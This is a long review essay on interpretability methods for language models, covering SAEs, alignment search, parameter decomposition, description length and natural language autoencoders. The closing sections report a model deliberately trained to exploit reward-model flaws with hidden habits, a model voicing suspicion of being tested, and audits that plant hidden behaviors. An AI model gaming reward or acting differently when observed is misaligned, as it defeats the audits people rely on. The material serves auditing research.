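| What the researchers swapped | Position of the answer to a science question | Continent of a city | Carry in addition |
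|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from alignment search | 74 | 75 | 54 |
| Selected neurons | 69 | 68 | 47 |
| Selected principal components | 72 | 62 | 37 |
| Selected SAE latents | 55 | 64 | 38 |
| The whole activation | 47 | 53 | 35 |

Alignment search trains its directions to score well on this measure, so its lead over the other methods is expected. Comparing neurons with latents is more informative because both had the same help. If SAEs had separated the network's variables, choosing among latents should have worked better than choosing among neurons, and it generally did not. The SAEs came from public collections, and Mueller and colleagues did not tune every method exhaustively, so better SAEs could narrow alignment search's lead. The benchmark also gives an SAE no credit for finding a real variable that the researchers did not include.

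The carry was the least successful of the proposed variables. Results were at chance level in Gemma 2 and only slightly encouraging in Llama. These results alone do not show whether the models use no carry or store one in a form that a set of directions cannot capture. Feucht's group found that Llama stores sums on circles, which gives some support to the first explanation, since a model that adds this way may not need a separate carry.

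### The need for linguistic theory

In the grammatical tasks, the hypotheses came from linguists. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, argue that anyone who wants to understand how language works, in a brain or a language model, must in practice use the constructs of linguistic theory "or else reinvent them". Their own studies of models relied on ideas such as case marking and the link between "who" and the gap it leaves later in a sentence. They think the alternative is pessimism about whether people can explain anything as complex as language. They do not claim that models follow any one theory exactly, and they accept that a model's analysis of a sentence can be wrong.

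The test with "any" supports their argument, since only someone who knew that "any" usually needs a negative context would have thought to compare "No athlete" with "The athlete". But a procedure that found the subject's grammatical number without being told about it would also have reinvented a linguistic construct, and Elman's tree of nouns and verbs came close to doing this. The argument is therefore stronger as a claim about what a good explanation will contain than as an objection to discovery procedures. It is also limited to language, since no comparable body of theory describes what determines whether a model flatters a user.

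A researcher who starts from theory can test only what somebody has proposed. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) notes that the number of possible algorithms is vast and that there is no systematic way to choose which ones to test. For month arithmetic, nobody could test ordinary addition as an alternative to rotation until someone had thought of it.

### Maps that fit any network

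The difficulty with the carry might suggest looking for variables in more complicated forms than directions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition on the same benchmark, methods with nonlinear functions substantially improved on earlier results at locating variables. The function converts each activation into another vector, and the researcher swaps part of that vector and converts the result back.

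Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a map with no restrictions makes the test empty. If their conditions hold, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it. They assume that:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- No two inputs give the same activation at any layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
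- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

If every input has its own activation, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from the activation and compute whatever variable the algorithm calls for. After a swap, the map can also produce an activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

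Sutter and colleagues showed that an algorithm can match a network that cannot do the task. They gave Pythia models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm has one variable for the order in which the names appear. With nonlinear maps, it perfectly matched randomly initialized models of every size on held-out test examples, although those models could not do the task. In the model with 410 million parameters, the most complex map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Maps restricted to directions came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

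The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In another experiment, one algorithm stayed near 50% even with nonlinear maps, probably because the maps were still too simple. But nonlinear maps can reach high accuracy even in an untrained network, so their high accuracy is not evidence of a mechanism. The improvement in the competition is therefore hard to interpret without results from a random network for comparison.

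Restricting the map to directions avoids the problem, but only by assuming that networks store variables as directions, so alignment search depends on much the same premise as an SAE. So far the restriction may not have caused researchers to miss much. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. This is only mildly reassuring, because researchers who mostly use linear methods would be unlikely to find such a case.

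### Many explanations of one small network

Even without complicated maps, several explanations can pass the same test. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks whether at least one input is 1 and then rules out the case where both are. Another checks separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then combines the results. The two algorithms always give the same answer but use different intermediate variables.

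The network was small enough to search almost exhaustively. Starting from the network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They could read each circuit's neurons as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. Starting from hypotheses, they tested two algorithms with interchange interventions and found 159 ways to place them in the network with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

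The problem grew with the size of the network. As the number of neurons in each hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Preferring the simplest explanation still did not narrow the options to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

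These are toy networks, and XOR has only four cases apart from noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A language model has to handle far more cases with the same parts, which should rule out more explanations. In support of this, training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations in one of the experiments. But language models also have far more parts, and Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale to show why.

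A researcher who only wants to predict or control a network may not care whether it uses the units in an explanation, as long as the explanation works, much as Harris saw no harm in having several phoneme systems. However, two explanations that predict the same result for every swap tested so far could predict different results for the next one. An engineer who relies on the wrong explanation to edit the network may therefore get an unexpected result.

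### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition is a discovery procedure whose objective depends partly on whether the network uses the units. It divides the network's weights, the fixed numbers that training sets, instead of its activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes a network's mechanisms into its weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them.

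In the current version, each piece of a weight matrix W reads the activation's strength along one direction v and writes that amount of another direction u. The pieces, plus a small remainder Δ, must add up to the original matrix, so

Wx = (v₁ · x)u₁ + (v₂ · x)u₂ + … + Δx

Suppose the two-neuron layer is followed by a matrix that uses both properties. The matrix could consist of one piece that responds to "Spanish" and another that responds to "question", or of one piece for each neuron. The table shows how many of the two pieces have an effect on each input.

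| Input | Activation | Pieces for the properties | Pieces for the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| English statement | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Spanish statement | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| English question | (1, −1) | 1 | 2 |
| Spanish question | (2, 0) | 2 | 1 |

The procedure is designed to explain each input with as few pieces as possible. If the inputs are equally common, it favors the pieces for the properties, which are used four times in total, over the pieces for the neurons, which are used five times.

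*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, which divided the whole network into large components and estimated each component's importance from gradients. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a successor that needs less compute. It uses small pieces like the ones above and trains a second network to predict which pieces are needed for each input, then tests those predictions by wholly or partly deleting random combinations of the other pieces. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) added adversarial deletions, which an optimizer chooses to change the output as much as possible. Their loss has two terms that penalize changes in the output under random and adversarial deletions, one that penalizes using many pieces, one that penalizes using any one piece too often, and one that keeps the remainder small.

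Deleting all the supposedly unneeded pieces at once would be a weaker test. If two pieces cancel each other out, deleting both leaves the output unchanged, but deleting only one changes it, so the stricter test counts both as needed.

It also discourages the kind of splitting in which an SAE has one latent for French recipes and another, with the same direction, for other French text. Two pieces of a matrix that respond to French would both act on every French text, because they are part of the weights. Either could count as unneeded on the recipes only if removing it left the output unchanged.

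A single piece can serve two unrelated functions, for example one when its reading is positive and another when it is negative. The penalty on frequent use is meant to separate them. For a piece needed on n inputs in a batch, the penalty is roughly n · log₂(1 + n). One piece needed on eight inputs has a penalty of about 25.4, while two pieces needed on four inputs each have a combined penalty of about 18.6. Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that this is the best way to make pieces simple.

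By their account, the earlier versions recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, including mechanisms that used superposition or were spread across neurons and layers. A later study recovered induction heads (attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence) from a small network trained on an artificial version of that task.

Bushnaq and colleagues then applied their method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 remained in use. The model needed an average of 205 of those 10,000 pieces per token, about 2%. With every piece kept, the model's prediction loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the needed pieces, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on how they defined "needed". The original model had reached that loss after 8% to 12% of its training.

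In the adversarial tests, the model still produced text that was not entirely nonsensical after 20 steps of searching for the most harmful deletions. After 160 steps, its predictions differed from the original model's by about 30 times as much. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the decomposition is not robust to this search, and argue that complete robustness would not be desirable either. Still, "unneeded" here means only that the model can do without a piece under moderately harmful deletions.

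The method also reconstructed the model's predictions better than transcoders with a similar number of active units. That advantage disappeared when both were trained on the same objectives, although the transcoders then overfitted more to their training objective. In a post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers call the method "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". This is a forecast, because their evidence comes from one model with about half as many parameters as GPT-2 small.

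Some of the pieces have clear functions. Two in the second attention layer work together to detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Their function is spread across several attention heads, so analyzing each head separately would have split it up. Bushnaq and colleagues did not specify this pattern in advance, but they described what the pieces do using two terms from linguistics, "existential" (as in "there is a problem") and "expletive" (as in "it is raining").

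## How to choose between rival sets of units

Clustering, sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition can return different units for the same network, and none of the tests so far identifies one set as correct. Chomsky thought linguists should settle for an evaluation procedure, which takes two proposed grammars and returns the better one. Researchers could compare two dictionaries of latents in the same way, but they would need a standard for judging which is better. The two main candidates are simplicity, measured by how briefly a dictionary describes the activations, and usefulness for practical tasks.

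### Counting the bits in a description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to somebody else. A complete message would contain:

- the names of the active latents
- their strengths
- the error that remains after the latents are added up
- the dictionary itself, which the sender transmits only once

The description length is the total number of bits in the message, and the shorter description is better. One bit settles one yes-or-no question, so naming one of 1,024 latents takes 10 bits. If a dictionary has D latents, L of them are active on each activation, and each strength takes B bits, then the names and strengths together take at most about

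L(B + log₂ D)

A larger dictionary usually needs fewer active latents, but identifying each one takes more bits. The sparsity penalty does not count those bits, so it still favors larger dictionaries after they have stopped being informative.

For one SAE on GPT-2 small with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active and 7 bits per strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider a useless dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. They give its description length as 13,993 bits, but their own formula gives about 2,006. They seem to have multiplied the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them. The SAE still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin, and the useless dictionary now takes fewer bits than sending the activations directly.

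They set a maximum error and compare only dictionaries that stay within it, without counting the bits needed to correct the remaining error. They acknowledge that the GPT-2 comparison is slightly unfair, because the SAE explains 93% of the variance while the other two codes lose nothing. Counting the missing bits could change the comparison. If correcting the error took 2 bits for each of the 768 numbers, it would add 1,536 bits and more than double the length of the SAE's description.

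They also leave out the bits needed to send the dictionary, since these become negligible when averaged over enough activations. This is reasonable only if the dictionary does not grow with the data. If it had one latent for each of a billion activations, naming a latent would take only 30 bits, but sending its direction would take another 5,376, as many as sending the activation itself.

### A small dictionary and a large one

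Suppose two dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 small reconstruct its activations equally well. The smaller one has 1,024 latents, with 32 active at a time, and naming each active latent takes 10 bits. The larger one has 65,536 latents, with 24 active at a time, and naming each active latent takes 16 bits. The table gives the bits per activation needed to record the active latents' names and strengths.

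| Code | Small dictionary | Large dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Names in order, 4 bits per strength | 448 | 480 |
| Names in order, 12 bits per strength | 704 | 672 |
| Names without order, 12 bits per strength | 586 | 593 |

The small and large dictionaries have equally long descriptions at 8 bits per strength. The large dictionary has fewer strengths to send, so its description is shorter when the strengths are more precise than that and longer when they are less precise.

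The formula includes bits for the order of the names, although the order carries no information. A more efficient code leaves the order out, which saves about 118 bits for 32 names but only 79 for 24. At 12 bits per strength, this change of code alone is enough to make the small dictionary better again.

The number of bits needed to send the dictionaries matters less here. If each number in a direction takes 8 bits, the large dictionary needs about 396 million more bits. Where it saves 32 bits per activation, the savings offset this after about 12 million activations, and researchers often train on billions.

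### When a combination deserves its own latent

Description length does better than sparsity on one problem from earlier, the tendency of SAEs to give common combinations their own latents. A more exact code takes account of how often each latent is active. If a latent is active on a share p of inputs, saying whether it is active takes an average of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. Suppose that half of all texts are Spanish, half are questions, and the two properties are independent. Two latents, one for each property, take 1 bit each, or 2 bits in total. An SAE could instead have three latents, for Spanish statements, English questions and Spanish questions. Each is active on a quarter of texts and takes 0.81 bits, for a total of 2.43. Yet the three latents are sparser, with an average of 0.75 active per text instead of 1. A penalty on active latents therefore favors the three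 combinations, while description length favors the two properties.

The result changes if the properties nearly always occur together. If 45% of texts are Spanish questions, 5% are Spanish statements and 5% are English questions, the two latents still take 2 bits but the three take only 1.57. Giving the combination its own latent is a sensible way to describe these texts. But the network might still use the two properties separately, and description length cannot show this because it depends only on how the activations are distributed.

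Ayonrinde and colleagues also argue for hierarchical dictionaries. Suppose half of all texts mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. Separate latents for "bird" and "other animal" take 0.81 bits each, or 1.62 in total. A hierarchical code uses one bit to record whether a text mentions an animal and, only if it does, a second bit to record whether the animal is a bird. This takes 1.5 bits on average.

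However, a code that used the fact that "bird" and "other animal" never occur together would also need only 1.5 bits. The best possible code takes the same number of bits for any two sets of latents that distinguish the same cases, so simplicity alone gives no reason to prefer one set. Ayonrinde and colleagues can prefer one because they require that people be able to understand each latent, or each tree of related latents, separately from the rest, and they count the bits for each separately too. This is a reasonable requirement for an explanation, but it concerns what readers can follow rather than how the network works.

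They tested the standard on SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, the one with the shortest description had latents that looked like pen strokes, which could appear in several digits. Sparser SAEs had latents that looked like whole digits, and less sparse ones had latents for small fragments. The strokes are encouraging because nobody specified them in advance. But this result comes from one level of error, with strengths rounded to about 5 bits, and the example with two dictionaries shows how much such choices can matter.

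### Detection and steering on AxBench

A researcher who wants to detect or control something in a model can ignore simplicity and choose units by how well they do the job. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on two such jobs in two Gemma 2 models. Rumbelow used the same benchmark, whose concepts come from automatic labels of SAE latents. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that contained each concept, and the scores below are averages over four layers.

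For detection, a method had to distinguish new texts with the concept from texts without it, some of which deliberately used a related word in a different sense to make the task harder. For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while the researchers pushed its activations toward the concept. GPT-4o-mini then gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

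| Method | Detection (guessing = 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between two averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent already paired with the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labeled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

SAEs did worse than simple methods on both tasks. For steering, asking the model to include the concept worked best. The difference between the average activations on texts with and without the concept also beat the SAE on both tasks, although this method needs labeled texts.

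The best units for detection were not the best for steering, so a ranking by usefulness depends on the intended use. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but was worse than the SAE at steering. Using labeled texts to choose latents improved detection but made steering slightly worse.

The benchmark tests labels as well as latents. If a latent has the label "dogs" but mainly makes the model write about pets in general, it scores badly on "dogs" even if it is a good unit. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels often describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and that this explains at least part of the SAEs' poor performance.

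Labels cannot explain a second set of negative results, which did not depend on written descriptions of the latents. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) describes an evaluation in which researchers trained classifiers on an SAE's representation of each text for 113 tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player. These classifiers did no better than ones trained on the model's own activations, even when examples were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabeled. According to Peng and colleagues, Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded to results like these by giving SAE research a lower priority.

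### A reply on steering

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They tested steering but not detection, on the larger of the two Gemma models, and changed how latents are labelled. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball", and matched each latent to the tags of the posts on which it was most often active. These tags replaced descriptions written by a language model.

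They considered only tags with at least 50 posts, removed latents that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. For several forums, the selected latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but they still did worse than prompting.

One successful latent is labeled "alcohol". When the researchers raised its activation and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. This answer scored 1.5 out of 2, which illustrates what the benchmark counts as good steering.

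Jørgensen and Hansen's new labels and their selection of latents are more likely causes of the improvement than steering strength or sparser SAEs. When they kept the original labels, the latents that their method had selected still steered better than random ones. They say that AxBench used one steering strength for all latents, while they tuned it for each, but Wu and colleagues report that AxBench also chose the strength separately for every concept. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that sparsity made little difference.

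The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting did better with the new labels than with the old ones, possibly because plain tags are easier to follow, and LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen also could not steer a Llama model well with this method.

The reply shows that some latents have strong effects that match their labels, which is more than AxBench suggested. But Wu and colleagues began with a list of concepts and tested how well each method could produce them, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen searched for the latents that worked best and kept those. Someone who needs to control a particular behavior cannot switch to a different one because it has a better latent.

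### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are weaker for acting on known concepts and stronger for discovering unknown ones, and they think this difference explains most of the disagreement about SAEs. Detection and steering start with a concept that somebody supplies, but in other tasks the researcher has to find the concept, as when asking what makes some news headlines more popular than others.

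The weakness arises because an SAE's output is computed from the activation and loses some of its information, so a classifier trained on the original activation has at least as much information to use. But that classifier needs labeled examples, and researchers can't label examples of a concept they haven't thought of. An SAE produces thousands of candidate units without labels, and a researcher can check which of them predict a headline's popularity, or which are active while a model adds two numbers.

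Peng and colleagues say that their distinction cleanly separates the positive results from the negative ones, but there are exceptions. Wu and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which SAEs did very well with a known concept, stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) in its code. In a more recent case, described below, SAEs did not reliably help to discover an unknown concept.

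The positive examples also support different conclusions. A sparse autoencoder for headlines helps researchers learn about headlines, but finding out what concepts a model uses for addition still requires interventions.

### Describing activations in words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) describes a method that does not use a dictionary. The method trains two modified copies of a language model. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word and writes four or five short pieces of text about it. The reconstructor produces an approximation of the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the approximation is close to the original.

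This objective doesn't require the text to make sense to a person. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries that Claude had written of the text leading up to each activation. They also added a penalty for drifting from the style of those summaries. The finished systems explain 60% to 80% of the variance in activations from three Claude models.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't return a fixed list of units. It can describe one activation as "a rhyme about a rabbit" and the next as "a joke about a hungry animal", without specifying whether the two descriptions refer to one feature or two. Researchers therefore don't have to choose a dictionary size, but they also can't count the units, match them between runs or check for gaps.

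The descriptions can lead to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect the training data. They found translated prompts paired with untranslated answers. In another test, the model had to complete a rhyme for "grab it", and the descriptions mentioned a rabbit before the model wrote the next line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, along with related words, and steered the model with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

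They also tested NLAs on a model that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. This training led it, for example, to put chocolate in recipes. AI agents given an NLA could work out the underlying cause without seeing the training data, but SAEs did not reliably help. The SAEs had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for exploiting reward models, which was the unit the agents needed.

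This comparison may have favored the NLA, because its two parts started as copies of the model under investigation, which had been trained on documents about the flaws, while the researchers trained the SAE only on general text. The layer also mattered, as an NLA for a later layer produced text that mentioned specific habits but not reward models.

Many details in the descriptions are false. In the rhyme example, the NLA's description quoted earlier lines that did not exist. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. However, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that, on three open models, false claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

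Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a false description can be enough to reproduce an activation, because the reconstructor only needs to tell that activation apart from others. A library's shelf number similarly identifies a book without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence from a similar system, whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

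The steering experiments partly address this objection, since editing a description unrelated to the model's behavior would be unlikely to change that behavior as predicted. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description so that even numbers earned a penalty instead of a reward, the model chose odd numbers more often. They took this as evidence that the NLA had captured the model's belief about the reward, but Šekrst and Geld point out that the same thing could happen if the activation stored the task's instructions or a tendency toward a particular answer.

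### Units as tools

Results like these support the pragmatic view that units are tools researchers choose for each task. A linear probe may be best for detecting a known concept, a prompt for controlling the output, an SAE for listing candidates, and an NLA for getting a first idea of why a model behaved strangely. On this view, researchers don't have to decide which method found the network's real units. Leask and colleagues came close to this position when they recommended trying SAEs of several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. Harris took a similar attitude to rival phoneme systems.

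This position has the advantage of making researchers compare a complicated method with simple ones, which many early studies of SAEs did not do thoroughly. It also lets them use an unreliable method safely when they can check its output, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did by looking for the faulty training data.

Choosing units by how well they perform on a task works less well for an audit, where a company or regulator wants to know whether a model has any dangerous property, including ones nobody has foreseen. An auditor who finds nothing needs some reason to think that the method would have found any problem that existed, and success on other tasks does not provide one. Suppose a dictionary detects 95 of 100 test concepts. This result suggests a detection rate of about 95% for dangerous properties only if the test concepts are a fair sample of those properties, and nobody can sample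 the ones that no one has thought of.

A useful method can miss many instances of a property even when researchers are looking for it. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The researchers read NLA descriptions at 50 random points in each response, which covered only a small part of it, and found this suspicion in fewer responses than when they read the model's own text. Reading the descriptions at every point soon becomes impractical because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behavior.

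A pragmatist can reply that no audit is complete, and that financial audits are worth paying for even though they miss some fraud. Researchers can plant hidden behaviors in test models, measure how often a method finds them, and combine methods that are likely to miss different things. This is probably the best current approach, and it gives auditors a much better basis for judging a method than readable examples do. But the detection rate applies only to the kinds of behavior that researchers thought to plant. A developer who reports that an audit found nothing should therefore say which behaviors the method has caught before, and should not present the result as evidence that the model has no other hidden behaviors.
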